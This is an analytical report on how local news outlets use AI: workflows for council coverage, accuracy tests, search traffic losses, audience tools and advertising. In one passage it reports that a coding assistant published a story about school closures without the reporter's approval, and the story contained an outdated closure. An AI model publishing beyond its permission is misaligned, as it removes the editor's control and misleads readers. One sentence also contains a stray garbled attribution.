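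Like the LMC, Piano has a commercial interest in the result. Its chief product officer comments throughout the report, often on the need for well-organised data, which is close to what Piano sells. A high figure can bring in business because hesitant publishers may worry that their competitors are already automating. But Digiday published the 18% alongside the 85%, so its readers could see that most of the work was at an early stage. Piano's sponsorship is probably a smaller part of the explanation than the definition or the sample.

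### Is the gap peculiar to news?

Similar gaps appear in other industries, although the best-known figure is less reliable than it sounds. Jarboe's claim that 88% of companies use AI as a tool and 12% have built a system comes from Notion's *The State of Global AI Transformation*. Notion, which sells workplace software, surveyed 6,118 people in ten markets between March and May 2026 through the research firm Qualtrics.

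Notion sorted the answers into four levels. Search Engine Journal's *Why 88% Of Companies Are Using AI Wrong* gives the shares:

| Level | Role of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thought partner: individuals draft and brainstorm with separate tools | 57% |
| 2 | Assistant | 31% |
| 3 | Teammate | 10% |
| 4 | System: agents run critical processes from start to finish | 2% |

The 12% combines levels 3 and 4, so only 2% have built a system by Notion's definition. The percentages are of respondents, several of whom may work for the same company. Notion surveyed only people who use AI or make decisions about it, so the results don't measure how many companies use AI.

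In the same survey, about 39% of organisations had integrated AI with their existing systems, including 55% of those at levels 3 and 4 and 37% of those at levels 1 and 2. Notion could therefore have reported that 2%, 12% or 39% of organisations had moved beyond chatbots, depending on its definition. Google Workspace, Google's office software business, used five levels based on how many departments use AI and for how many purposes. It found that 3% of organisations were highly transformed and 72% were in the early stages.

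In all these studies, individual use is much more common than organised use. The LMC's 16% falls within their range for business in general, so it is poor evidence that local media are unusually slow. Showing that would require using the same questionnaire in several industries.

Search Engine Journal reports that the most senior people in Notion's survey were six times as likely as ordinary staff to work at levels 3 and 4. The LMC's 16% could therefore be too high if most respondents were executives answering about themselves.

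| Study | What it counts | What it can confirm | What it cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local News Initiative on the Associated Press survey, 2022 | Local newsrooms | Lack of time and money held back AI before ChatGPT | Current use |
| Papper and colleagues, late 2024 | US television stations | A third of news directors reported some AI activity | How many staff use AI assistants |
| Reuters Institute, 2024 | UK journalists | Most use AI, and managers use it more often | Use in American outlets or in sales departments |
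| Digiday, late 2025 | Publishers, through 40 professionals | Use of AI for several internal tasks | A precise adoption rate |
| Russell and colleagues, summer 2025 | Published newspaper articles | Local papers publish AI text, often without disclosure | Use that leaves no trace in an article |
| Cronkite School, 2022–2025 | Public AI projects | Few of these projects target revenue | The share of outlets with AI business processes |
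| Digiday with Piano, 2026 | Publishers, through 80 respondents | Assistants are near universal and most business-side work is at the pilot stage | Whether small local outlets automate as much |
| Notion, spring 2026 | People who use or manage AI in many industries | Individual use runs ahead of organised use | How many companies use AI at all |

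## What turns occasional AI use into a repeatable process?

To turn occasional AI use into a repeatable process, a local outlet has to define the inputs, steps and checks and decide who is responsible. The tool is often the chatbot its staff already use. In the LMC's study, 97% used AI assistants, but only 16% had set up a process like this.

### What journalists use AI assistants for

Much everyday use of AI is clerical. Transcription and translation are among the three most common uses by British journalists, according to *With reservations* (2025), LMU Munich's summary of its researchers' survey of 1,004 journalists. The Reuters Institute reports that story research ties for fourth among 31 tasks ranked by daily use, alongside a writing category that includes headlines. At least once a month, only 4% of the journalists use AI to generate audio and only 2% use it to generate video.

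Broadcasting Alliance's *Using AI to Write Better Local News Copy*, a guide for small television stations, describes a typical case in which a reporter returns from a council meeting with notes and a few quotes, and AI turns them into a first draft. AI can then suggest headlines, shorten the story for social media and the newsletter, and translate it into Spanish. The reporter must still supply the facts and the local knowledge, for instance that a contractor bidding for school work is related to a member of the school board.

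These tasks come up every day in much the same form, so they are good candidates for a repeatable process. But if each reporter uses private prompts, nobody else learns which ones work.

### Four newsroom experiments

The Local Media Association (LMA), a trade group separate from the LMC, has helped 21 publishers test AI in its AI Community Journalism Lab, with money from the Walton Family Foundation. The LMA presented four of the experiments at its annual conference.

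| Outlet | What it tried | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| The Durango Herald, Colorado | A website chatbot that takes tips from readers and finds stories in the archive | Within minutes of its launch, a reader sent word of a child hurt in a chairlift accident, which the newsroom confirmed by phone |
| Southeast Missourian | An AI editorial assistant that comments on drafts | 79% of reporters and 89% of editors said it improved their stories |
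| The Baltimore Times | A form for stories from readers and local groups, which AI turns into drafts for human review | No figures |
| Shaw Media, a newspaper group | Audio versions of articles, and playlists of the most-read stories in six counties | Enthusiastic comments from listeners, but no figures |

The LMA describes the experiments as "proving" that AI can make newsrooms more efficient, but none of these results measures time. The Missourian's percentages show that its staff liked the tool, but not whether readers would have noticed a difference, and in a small newsroom 89% of editors could be eight out of nine. Having an editor blindly compare stories written with and without the tool would have provided better evidence. The Herald's scoop is a good story, but the same reader might have emailed the paper if the AI hadn't been available.

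The Baltimore Times' system looks most like a repeatable process because every story arrives on the same form and somebody reviews each draft before publication. The LMA followed a similar routine for its report on the conference session. AI transcribed the audio and wrote a first draft, which the LMA's staff edited.

### Covering a council meeting

A reporter who pastes the transcript of a council meeting into ChatGPT and asks for a story may get a good one. But a colleague who covers the next meeting may word the request differently, forget to attach the agenda and trust a figure that the first reporter would have looked up. A repeatable process for the same job has six steps: collecting the documents, transcribing the recording, drafting to a template, checking the draft, getting an editor's approval and logging the errors.

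Before the meeting, someone collects the agenda and a list of council members and regular speakers, and afterwards they download the recording. These steps prevent missed agenda items and misspelled names. City Bureau, a Chicago nonprofit, pays residents to document public meetings. Its *Many Organizations Are Using AI Coverage* (2026) quotes one who complained that members often don't say their names or have name cards. City Bureau now uses AI to draft a briefing from past notes, covering the public body's background, regular speakers, recent topics and jargon. Human editors then correct it. The design took ten months of work with users in three cities. A small paper could get much of the benefit from a shared list of names.

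Next, software transcribes the recording. Nicholas De Leon, a senior reporter at Consumer Reports, built the news site Tucson Daily Brief in his spare time. His software transcribes the audio of streamed meetings and drafts a report, which he checks against the transcript, edits and approves. The transcription can mangle Spanish-language names, according to *The Newsroom They're Trying to Build* (2026), from the podcast The Sam Ellis Show, which has an AI host and human editors. Time stamps in the transcript let an editor check a doubtful quote without searching through three hours of audio.

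The language model then drafts to a template, which might have fields for each decision, the vote, the cost, the objections and the next date. An editor will notice an empty field beside "vote", but could easily miss that a smoothly written story never gives the result. The template also needs room for what residents say. One of De Leon's reports included that people had come to request a city-owned utility, although the council wasn't voting on it.

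Someone then has to check names, votes and sums of money against the official record, and quotes against the recording. Checking each statement in the draft against the record catches errors, but to find omissions, the checker has to read through the record and look for what the draft left out. The checker should also look for lost attributions. In tests on the kinds of documents reporters search, *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found that language models turned claims by a named source into general statements. For example, "the developer said the project would create 50 jobs" might become "the project will create 50 jobs", so readers no longer learn that the claim comes from a developer who wants planning permission.

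A second AI model can do some of this checking. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) tested how well models find errors in summaries of conversations. GPT-5 was good at finding missing contributions and distorted opinions, but only moderately good at finding words credited to the wrong speaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at finding those misattributions but weaker on several other errors. Since the two models had different weaknesses, a clean report from either one doesn't prove that a newsroom's draft is correct.

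Even a draft that matches its source can be wrong. Software at the Croatian site Moj Kraj found one source for a film educator's date of death but missed another that gave a different date. The publisher corrected the obituary after the Croatian Film Association contacted him.

Requiring the editor's approval prevents accidental publication. De Leon said a coding assistant put a story about planned school closures online without his specific approval. The story included a school the district had already taken off the closure list. The assistant now needs his explicit permission before it changes anything readers can see.

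Other publishers do without this step. Daily News, which turns public-meeting transcripts into local news sites, has no local editor at 11 of its 45 publications, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news*. One of its human editors, a part-time contracts attorney, runs the San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland editions in four to six hours a day. Kahn's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (2026) describes an Italian site, Redazione Zero, where AI verifiers can block an article but no human reviews it before publication. Its publisher accepts responsibility for errors and bans crime and court reporting. A local paper can hardly stop covering the courts, so it needs an editor more. Its readers probably want one too. The wish for human review "came out very, very strong" in Local Media Association's *2025 News Consumer Insights* (2025), a survey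 of 1,417 news consumers.

Finally, the checker logs each error and its likely cause so the newspaper doesn't have to correct the same mistake every week. If the software misspells a councillor's name three times, somebody adds the correct spelling to the list the software works from. The Virginia site ARLnow made this kind of repair in 2023, when its AI-written newsletter became wordy and described past events in the present tense. According to Poynter, the founder adjusted the system and began adding ways to edit the newsletter by hand.

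### How accurate are AI summaries of council meetings?

Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, tested AI tools on this task with a team of academics, journalists and research assistants. For Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025), they ran ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity Pro on transcripts and minutes from local government meetings in Clayton County, Georgia; Cleveland, Ohio; and Long Beach, New York.

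Three prompts asked for a summary of about 200 words and three for about 500 words. The team ran each prompt five times in each tool because chatbots' answers to the same question vary slightly, which produced 120 AI summaries per meeting. The team compared these with summaries written by people, which took three to four hours each, while the tools took about a minute.

The short summaries from every tool except Gemini outperformed the human ones, with more facts and almost no invented details. The long summaries contained only about half the facts in the human versions, and more invented details than the short ones. The team therefore advised journalists to use long AI summaries only for background and to verify the facts in short ones.

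ChatGPT-4o was the most reliable tool, with false or invented facts "consistently below 1 percent". Even a rate that low adds up over a news story. If each fact has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a story with 30 facts has a 26% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99^30). A paper that ran four such meeting stories a week would publish about one with an error every week if nobody checked, or about one every two weeks at half that error rate.

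Among the short prompts, the plainest ("Give me a short summary of this document") produced the most accurate summaries, which is slight evidence against templates. Detailed instructions can make a draft worse, so a paper should compare a template with a plain request before adopting it.

These tools are from August 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved a great deal since. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In blind comparisons, human judges ranked the human summary above the model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, but GPT and Claude scored higher than people for coherence.

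Liu and colleagues tested material such as very long documents, science news and European Union legislation, but no council meetings, and newer models have come out since. An outlet could learn more by running a current model on ten old meetings that its reporters covered thoroughly, then counting the errors and missing facts.

### How much time does a process save?

A hypothetical newspaper covers four council meetings a week. A reporter takes 3.5 hours to write up each one from the recording, which is the middle of the range in Schellmann's test. With the AI process, the reporter instead spends 45 minutes checking each draft, so the weekly work falls from 14 hours to 3. If the process took 44 hours to set up, the 11 hours saved each week would make up for that in four weeks.

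The result depends heavily on the checking time:

| Checking time per meeting | Hours saved per week | Weeks to repay 44 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 11 | 4 |
| 1.5 hours | 8 | 5.5 |
| 2 hours | 6 | about 7 |
| 3 hours | 2 | 22 |
| 3.5 hours | 0 | never |

An hour of upkeep a week, spent on the error log and repairs, would increase the four weeks in the first row to 4.4 and the 22 weeks in the fourth row to 44.

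A checker who looks up only the names, votes, sums and quotes in the draft might well finish in 45 minutes. Making sure the draft leaves out nothing important requires going through the whole meeting, which may take three hours. The quicker check therefore saves the most time but is worst at finding omissions, which were the main weakness of the long summaries in 2025. Comparing the draft with the agenda is a reasonable compromise, since it shows whether an agenda item is missing, though not whether the draft left out an unexpected comment from a resident.

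The example also assumes that the reporter would otherwise have worked from the recording. A reporter who attended the meeting and could write it up from notes in an hour would save only 15 minutes. A paper that had stopped covering a council would save no time but would gain a story.

### Why few outlets get this far

Wills complains that AI use is scattered within organisations. A good prompt is often saved in one employee's private account, so the organisation loses it when that employee leaves. The software is scattered too. The council's recording may be on the city's website, the transcript in one program, the chatbot in another and the article in the publishing system, so someone has to copy text between them. Digiday notes that automated workflows usually need more technical investment, customisation and maintenance than ready-made assistants.

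Local papers of various sizes have trouble with their publishing software, not only with AI. AAN Publishers' *AAN Launches First 2026 Cohort of the Tech Stack Checklist Program* reports that thirteen local publications, some with revenue in the millions, joined a programme to find and close gaps in their software.

A process also needs someone responsible for it. When a city moves its recordings to a new website, somebody has to notice and repair the link. *Artificial Intelligence in Local News*, a 2022 Associated Press study, warned that a failed experiment can ruin a local newsroom. Chatbots have since made such experiments much cheaper, but somebody still has to maintain the result.

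Training takes relatively little time. Broadcasting Alliance recommends a few hours of guided practice and a few weeks of close supervision, even for reporters who already use AI at home. Three hours of guided practice for each of five reporters would add 15 hours to the 44 in the example.

Schellmann writes that most news organisations have AI policies, but that these are typically abstract and don't address a journalist's daily work. Many reporters therefore judge tools by what one data reporter calls "vibe checks". Broadcasting Alliance proposes a short written policy that lists what staff may, must and must not do. For example, it would allow first drafts based on a reporter's own information, require a person to check every factual claim, and ban fabricated material.

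Some staff may not want a repeatable process, because reporters who fear for their jobs have little reason to write down how they work. In the British survey, 62% of journalists considered AI a large or very large threat to journalism, and only 15% a large or very large opportunity. *Scripps' Digital First Approach Brings Increased Focus on AI in the Newsroom* (Butts, 2026) reports that the American television group regards its new way of working as much a cultural change as a technological one. Scripps is starting with a dozen of its smaller markets, but it announced the change together with 268 job cuts.

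### The LMC's AI Accelerator

The AI Accelerator is meant to address several of these obstacles. The LMC and Stellis AI begin by assessing each outlet. Wills told Abu-Fadel that an outlet is ready when it knows where technology can solve workflow problems and has enough leadership support and technical expertise to get beyond experiments. By that definition, buying a lot of AI software does not by itself make an outlet ready.

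The Knight Foundation's money reaches the Accelerator through the News Media Help Desk. In 2024, the foundation had already put $2.5 million into Digital On-Demand Services, the Local Media Consortium's consulting network. The consortium planned for the network to take on 300 projects a year by its third year. The network may matter more to a small paper than the assessment, because the paper can probably guess that its software systems don't connect but has nobody to connect them.

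John Humenik, who directs the LMA's lab, agrees with Wills that outlets should find the bottleneck before they buy software. In Local Media Association's *New research shows survey respondents want human involvement, guardrails, transparency* (2025), he advises newsrooms to identify first the workflow problem they want to solve. In the council meeting example, transcripts and AI drafts will probably help if a paper misses meetings because nobody has time to listen to the recordings. But if finished stories already wait two days for the only editor, faster drafts will just lengthen her queue. She would gain more from a tool that catches routine mistakes before stories reach her, or from a second person with authority to approve stories.

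Wills also recommends ethical rules and gradual tests instead of rushing to adopt each new model. Such a process should still work when the model changes, because the agenda, the checks and the editor's approval stay the same. The newspaper would still need to repeat its accuracy test, since a new model may make different mistakes.

### When a single prompt is enough

Some uses of AI aren't worth turning into a process. If a task comes up once a month and AI saves 20 minutes each time, it saves four hours a year. A process that takes ten hours to design would need two and a half years to save that much time, and the software would probably change before then.

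Large projects can be one-offs too. The Toronto Star used AI to analyse more than 4,000 municipal decisions, with journalists in control, according to Newsroom America's *Toronto Star Used AI to Analyse 4,000 Municipal Decisions* (2026). An investigation like that needs careful checks and a record of its method that others can examine, but it doesn't need a permanent workflow unless the paper repeats the analysis.

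Ad hoc use is also better when reporters want variety. They gain little from asking for ten angles on a school budget the same way every time, especially since Liu and colleagues found that different models already write in a similar style. People also discover new uses by experimenting. At the Southeast Missourian, some reporters began using the editorial assistant before writing, to prepare for interviews and find follow-up angles. A strict procedure for finished drafts might have prevented that.

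Unpredictable news is a weaker reason to avoid a process. Ryan Merket, who runs the AI-based technology site RuntimeWire, spotted a disclosure in a security conference transcript and gave it to his system, which checked it against official materials and earlier records. Kahn reports that the first version went online about six minutes later. Although Merket couldn't have predicted the story, he had already decided how the system would check it.

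For a local outlet, a process makes most sense when a task comes up often, follows similar steps each time and could embarrass the paper if it went wrong. Council coverage, obituaries and election results all fit that description. A small weekly may have only three or four such tasks, so it could use AI sensibly with two processes and many improvised prompts.

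## Can AI help local outlets win and keep an audience?

A local paper gains little from writing up council meetings faster if fewer people read the result. Medill found that traffic to local newspapers' websites had halved, over four years according to 久遠. AI search is probably one of the causes. Some AI tools might win readers back, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for the drop in traffic.

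### How AI search reduces visits

For about twenty years, someone who wanted to know when the town pool opened would search Google and get a list of links, including one to the local paper. A reader who clicked that link saw some advertisements, perhaps a second story and a newsletter sign-up box. Publishers call visits that come from links on other services referral traffic.

AI search answers the question on the results page or in a chatbot, often using text from a local paper's site. It may still show links, but someone who only wanted an opening time has no reason to click, so the paper can supply the answer without getting a visit. CNN Newsource's guide for local newsrooms, *News in the Age of AI Search* (2026), describes this as a weakening of the connection between visibility and traffic.

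Chatbots send very few readers in return. Columbia Journalism Review cites a finding by TollBit, a marketplace for publishers and AI firms, that AI search bots send 95.7% less click-through traffic than ordinary Google searches. TollBit has an interest in the subject, but data from the analytics firm Chartbeat, reported in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), also show few referrals. Page views from ChatGPT more than tripled in the year to December 2025, yet chatbots still supplied less than 1% of publishers' referrals. Page views from Google Search fell by 34% in the same period.

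### How much have local outlets lost?

Local media companies have lost 25% to 50% of their traffic, according to the LMC's Fran Wills in AdExchanger's *Local Publishers Hit By AI Traffic Drops Collaborate For Revenue Relief*. The article gives no period, sample or method, so the range is best treated as an estimate from someone who talks to many publishers.

The figure has also changed meaning as others repeated it. AdExchanger presents it as a fall in traffic, while Grant (2026), in *Everyone's bracing for the search apocalypse. But are we all feeling fine?*, uses it as a fall in search referrals. If a site gets 40% of its visits from search and loses half of those, its total traffic falls by only 20%. Grant notes that nobody has yet published a breakdown of search referrals for American local news.

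Other measurements each cover part of the question:

- Chartbeat found that search referrals fell by 60% over two years at small publishers, by 47% at medium-sized ones and by 22% at large ones. Small means 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, which would describe many local papers, but Chartbeat's clients include all kinds of websites around the world.
- The most-visited local newspaper sites had less traffic in July, August and September 2026 than a year earlier, according to Similarweb estimates in Culpepper (2026), in *Traffic is declining for local newspapers*. PennLive, in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, fell from about 12.5 million visits in August 2025 to 8.2 million in August 2026, or 34%. Single months vary a great deal, though. PennLive had only about 4.6 million visits in July.
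- Medill's previous report found that traffic to the 100 largest newspapers had fallen by more than 45% in four years. Only 11 of them grew, according to What Works' *Digital startups are a bright spot* (2025).

AI search can't explain all of this. The four-year declines began well before Google put AI answers at the top of American search results in 2024, and AdExchanger reports that social platforms had already cut traffic by keeping users inside their own apps. The news cycle matters too. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows visits to top American news sites falling 30% from their peak, but the peak was November 2024, the month of a presidential election.

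The outlook for search is still poor. Reeves (2026), in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*, reports a forecast that Google traffic to eight large British publishers will halve by the third quarter of 2027. Local publishers may do better than that, because a chatbot can't summarise last night's council vote until somebody has reported it. Grant cites the advertising exchange Index Exchange, which counted requests to fill ad slots at 1,200 publishers in 2025. Each page load typically triggers such requests, so they are a rough guide to page views. Requests fell by 7% for news and politics, compared with 14% on average and 40% to 50% for health and careers.

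Some of the lost visitors were also never local. In February 2026 Google changed Discover, its feed of suggested articles, and Syracuse.com lost 36% of its placements there. The losses were mostly in Florida and California, and its New York audience held steady. Grant also cites research by the consultancy Mather, which found that publishers were losing casual readers faster than regular ones. A local outlet whose visits fall 30% may therefore lose a much smaller share of the residents who rely on it.

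### What would it take to replace the visits?

A hypothetical site gets 200,000 visits a month, 40% of them from search. If it loses 30% of its search visits, it loses 24,000 visits a month, or 12% of its total. If each new newsletter subscriber makes six extra visits a month, the site needs 4,000 new subscribers to make up the loss.

| Share of visits from search | Fall in search visits | Visits lost per month | Newsletter readers needed |
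|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| 40% | 30% | 24,000 | 4,000 |
| 40% | 60% | 48,000 | 8,000 |

The last row uses Chartbeat's figure for small publishers. In every row, the six visits must be ones the reader would not have made otherwise. A loyal reader who used to open the homepage every morning and now arrives through the newsletter does not replace any lost visits.

In the second row, the site still has 56,000 search visits a month. If 1% of those led to a newsletter sign-up, the site would gain 560 readers a month and reach 4,000 in just over seven months, assuming nobody unsubscribed. That is achievable, but it gets harder each year as search visits fall.

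Newspaper executives have mostly reached the same conclusion. In a poll that Grant reports, two-thirds said that Google search supplied a third or less of their traffic, and none expected it to grow. Half said they were responding with email, text messages or their own reader data. Hardly any were paying to replace the lost visits, and the most common monthly budget for Google advertisements was zero. Paying for clicks to an ordinary article is a poor bargain because few visitors subscribe, but paying for clicks to a newsletter sign-up page might make sense.

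### What the AI tools do

Published trials with a comparison group are hard to find for any of the audience tools below, at least at local outlets, so most of what follows about their effects is inferred from how they work.

Article recommendation chooses the stories in a site's "read next" box. Popularity ranking shows everyone the same most-read stories. Text matching picks stories similar to the one a reader has just finished, such as another school board story. Collaborative filtering suggests stories read by people with similar reading histories. It needs a lot of click data, which a small site doesn't have, and it has no data at all for a new visitor or a story that went online ten minutes ago. Text matching works in both cases, so it probably suits a local paper better. But no method can do much for a loyal reader of a paper that publishes eight stories a day, because she may have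 already seen them all.

The Brown Institute's Local News Lab has worked on recommendations with The Philadelphia Inquirer and The Texas Tribune as part of a programme of trials, according to NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *AI & Local News Initiative Organizations*. That source gives no results, and both outlets are far larger than a typical weekly.

A smaller outlet could run its own trial more easily than the test of contract renewals, which needed 2,500 advertisers. If 3% of visitors click on a recommended story and the outlet hopes new software will raise this to 3.3%, it would need about 53,000 visitors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A site with 200,000 monthly visits could probably manage that in a month or two. Clicks are a weak measure of success, so the outlet should also check whether visitors who see the new software's recommendations come back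 more often.

Personalised newsletters apply the same methods to email. An editor might choose the top three stories for everyone and let software fill the rest according to each reader's town, stated interests or past clicks. To test whether this helps, the outlet can split its list at random and send half the readers the ordinary edition. With 4,000 readers, it would probably detect a rise in the weekly click rate from 20% to 24%, but it could easily miss a rise to 21%.

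The propensity models that estimate who will pay can also predict who will cancel. A subscriber who used to visit daily, hasn't opened a newsletter for three weeks and has a payment card about to expire gets a high risk score. The paper then has to act on the score, for example by calling the subscriber. A paper with 2,000 subscribers might lose 60 each month. If a good model flagged the 200 subscribers most at risk, the list might include 30 of those 60. If phone calls persuaded one in ten of those 30 to stay, the paper would keep three subscribers a month after making 200 calls.

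Proving that the calls work is harder than making the prediction. In this example, 15% of flagged subscribers leave. To detect a cut to 10%, the paper would need to compare about 680 flagged subscribers who got a call with 680 who didn't, and it would take roughly seven months to flag that many. A chain with fifty papers could do it in about a week, which is one reason these models suit chains better than independents.

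Translation and audio make a finished story available to people who can't or won't read it in English on a screen. They could bring in new readers as well as keep existing ones, and each extra version costs little. For local outlets, the obvious problem is errors in names. The Gazette, in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, offers audio versions of its articles through Instaread and warns that some words may be mispronounced. A list of local names with their pronunciations would help, much like the list of councillors' names for transcripts. A good test of audio would be to offer it on a random half of stories and compare how many people finish the stories with and without it, whether by reading or listening.

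### Chatbots that answer from an outlet's own reporting

A news chatbot usually searches the outlet's archive for passages that match the reader's question, then uses a language model to write an answer from them. If the search finds nothing, the chatbot should tell the reader that it found no answer. This design reduces invented answers but limits the chatbot to what the outlet has published and someone has loaded into it.

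The most informative local pilot comes from the University of North Carolina. *Why we built an audience-focused research project to test AI chatbots*, from the Center for Innovation and Sustainability in Local Media, describes the Local NewsBot Studio, which built chatbots with four outlets in the American Southeast. Atlanta Civic Circle's chatbot answered questions about the 2025 local elections. The chatbots at Chapelboro and the Henrico Citizen guided readers through local coverage, and the one at The News Reporter in Whiteville, North Carolina, dealt with subscriptions, advertisements and obituaries. Each took less than a month to build and needed no technologist at the outlet.

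Few people used the four chatbots, which received 185 questions in 45 days, or about one per chatbot per day. Around a third of conversations ended with "I don't know". The chatbots relied on spreadsheets that people compiled by hand, so they often couldn't answer a question as natural as "What's the latest story?" Upkeep was the hardest part for the newsrooms, as it was with automated council coverage.

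Chatbots with a narrow job did best, and one newsroom had fewer repetitive customer service calls. That helps a small paper where employees do several jobs, but it saves time more than it wins readers. The center reports no comparison between visitors who were offered a chatbot and those who weren't, so the pilot can't show whether chatbots made anyone return more often. Even a perfect comparison would have found very little with only 185 questions.

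An automatic link to the publishing system would fix the outdated answers, and newer models would probably handle the questions better, but neither change would necessarily bring in more questions. To use the local paper's chatbot, a resident who already has ChatGPT on her phone has to remember that it exists and expect it to have information that ChatGPT doesn't.

### What do readers accept?

The survey of 1,417 news consumers in the Local Media Association's *How should newsrooms use AI?* (2025) asked about 18 possible uses of AI. Six of them bear on audience:

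| Use of AI | Acceptable | Neutral or unsure | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating into other languages | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Converting text to audio | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| Summarising stories into briefs | 39% | 23% | 38% |
| Chatbots that answer readers' questions | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| Creating newsletters | 21% | 22% | 58% |
| Creating audio or podcasts | 14% | 22% | 64% |

Respondents were fairly comfortable with AI that changes the form of a journalist's finished story, but much less comfortable with AI that creates something. A computer voice reading out an article had nearly four times the support of an AI-made podcast, although the two could sound much the same. Respondents' wariness of AI in newsletters is awkward because newsletters are the executives' favourite response to the loss of search traffic. Readers might mind less if an editor wrote the newsletter and software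 only ordered the links, but the survey didn't ask about that.

The 21 outlets in the association's AI lab recruited respondents, who were not typical of the public, through articles, columns and social media posts. Nearly half were 65 or older, and Trusting News, which designed the questionnaire, reports in *AI research with LMA newsrooms' audiences reinforces need for transparency* that 86.5% used news at least once a day. The answers can help an outlet avoid annoying loyal readers, but it can learn little from them about the people it has yet to win. Only 2.2% of respondents were Hispanic, for example, so the support for translation comes almost entirely from people who would not need a Spanish edition.

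*The Medill Survey 2026* (Edgerly and Franklin, 2026) questioned 1,223 adults from the general public in the Chicago area and found that they too were deeply sceptical of AI in news for anything beyond checking spelling and grammar. They were uncomfortable with AI summaries, with AI deciding which stories to prioritise, and with personalised coverage, which the Local Media Association's list left out. The unease is therefore not confined to older, loyal readers.

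People's survey answers may differ from what they do. Many who dislike the idea of personalised news presumably scroll through personalised feeds every day. Answers also depend somewhat on wording. In the Local Media Association's survey, 37% were comfortable with their local outlet using AI to assist its journalism if people guided and verified it, and 48% were uncomfortable. When asked about using AI to free journalists to cover more stories, 42% were in favour, 24% were against and a third were unsure. Nearly everyone (98%) wanted to know when an outlet had used AI, so a paper that personalises its newsletter without telling readers risks alienating those it most needs to keep.

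### Can better tools create demand for local news?

A more basic doubt about all these tools, and about calling the audience opportunity "untapped", is that people may have lost interest in local news. If they have, better recommendations won't bring them back. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who paid close attention to local news fell from 37% in 2016 to 21% in December 2025.

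Nearly all of that fall came before January 2024, when the figure was already 22%, so AI answers in Google can't have caused most of the loss of interest. The Chicago survey also found stable interest between 2024 and 2026, with 54% following local news daily and 85% using a local news provider at least weekly. These shares are much higher than Pew's because checking the headlines every day is easier than following the news closely.

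The decline may be partly due to a shrinking supply of local news. Horowitz, in *Digital Grabs an Increasing Share of Local News' Audience*, argues that people pay less attention partly because so many newspapers have closed. Horowitz also notes that 80% of Americans consider local outlets at least somewhat important to their community, though that is easy to say in a survey.

People have also shifted toward getting local news on smartphones. In the Chicago area, the share who often get it from television fell from 52% to 47% in two years, and the share for radio fell from 34% to 25%, while the share for smartphones rose from 62% to 67%. AI can help a radio station turn its report on a council meeting into a text story and a newsletter item without hiring a web editor. This would reach people who still want the news but no longer listen to the radio.

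In a survey of adults and teenagers described in the American Press Institute's *Make one high-value coverage area easier to find or use*, 65% regularly followed local weather or traffic, more than any other local topic. This is less encouraging for local papers, because people can already get both on their phones without them. But 41% named local news as the best source of useful information, ahead of national news, influencers and AI chatbots.

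Demand for local news also rises during major events. Editor and Publisher's *When the news matters most, people still turn to local media* (2026) reports that Election Day traffic was 61% above the daily average across the network of BLOX Digital, which supplies publishing software to local media. On the invented site with 200,000 monthly visits, that would be about 4,000 extra visits, or a sixth of the visits it loses from search each month. The site would need a way to keep those visitors, such as a newsletter that sends them their precinct's results.

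Outlets that gained readers in 2026 mostly did so by offering something people already wanted. Culpepper reports that visits to the Cape Coral Breeze, a Florida weekly, rose by 139% in August as readers voted for their favourite local businesses. The paper sent voters through its homepage so they would see the news. The Bozeman Daily Chronicle grew by 49% after launching a faster, simpler website, and The Cornell Daily Sun gained a million visits by breaking a story about a lawsuit. *Newsletters, obits, and the world's longest yard sale* (Benton, 2026) adds newsletters and obituaries to the list. The site Grice Connect explained that death is "a large social driver" in the rural south.

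None of these publishers credited AI, but AI could make some of the same ideas affordable elsewhere. Suppose a county paper considers a weekly newsletter for a town where 400 people would read it. If it takes an editor five hours at $30 an hour, the newsletter costs about 38 cents per reader each week, and the paper will probably decide against it. If AI collects the paper's stories, obituaries and event listings and the editor spends one hour checking them, the cost falls to less than 8 cents. This works only if the town produces enough news to fill the newsletter, and somebody still has to go there and report it.

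## Can AI bring local outlets more revenue?

AI could help a local outlet sell more advertising, sell new services to local businesses, and price subscriptions better. AI companies could also pay the outlet to use its articles. Such licensing has produced the clearest income so far, but mostly for large publishers. A small paper can probably do the most to increase its advertising sales, because it can start with a chatbot and a list of potential advertisers.

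### Advertising sales

Newspaper executives most want AI to help them sell advertising. *Dear AI* (Grant, 2026) reports on a poll of 50 executives by the consultancy Blue Engine Collaborative and the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, a Philadelphia nonprofit. Asked what one thing they would have an AI assistant build for their business, more than a third described something for sales. Publishers have therefore already thought of ways AI could bring in revenue, even if the LMC is right that these opportunities are "untapped".

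AI could help papers find prospects by comparing their customer lists with new business registrations. It can pick out, say, a dentist who has just opened and has never advertised. Matt Paxton, who publishes The News-Gazette in Lexington, Virginia, wants a simple customer database that would suggest prospects this way. Reed Anfinson of the Swift County Monitor-News wants help reaching businesses outside his area, which a small staff rarely has time to do.

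One unnamed executive in the north-east already has a tool for drafting proposals. It compares an assessment of the advertiser's needs with information about the advertiser's industry, then matches the result to the paper's products and rate card. The sales representative gets a customised proposal. Grant gives no figures for time saved or contracts won, so the example shows that a newspaper can build such a tool, but not that the tool pays for itself. A paper copying the idea should take prices from the rate card rather than from the language model, since an advertiser may hold the paper to a discount that the model invented.

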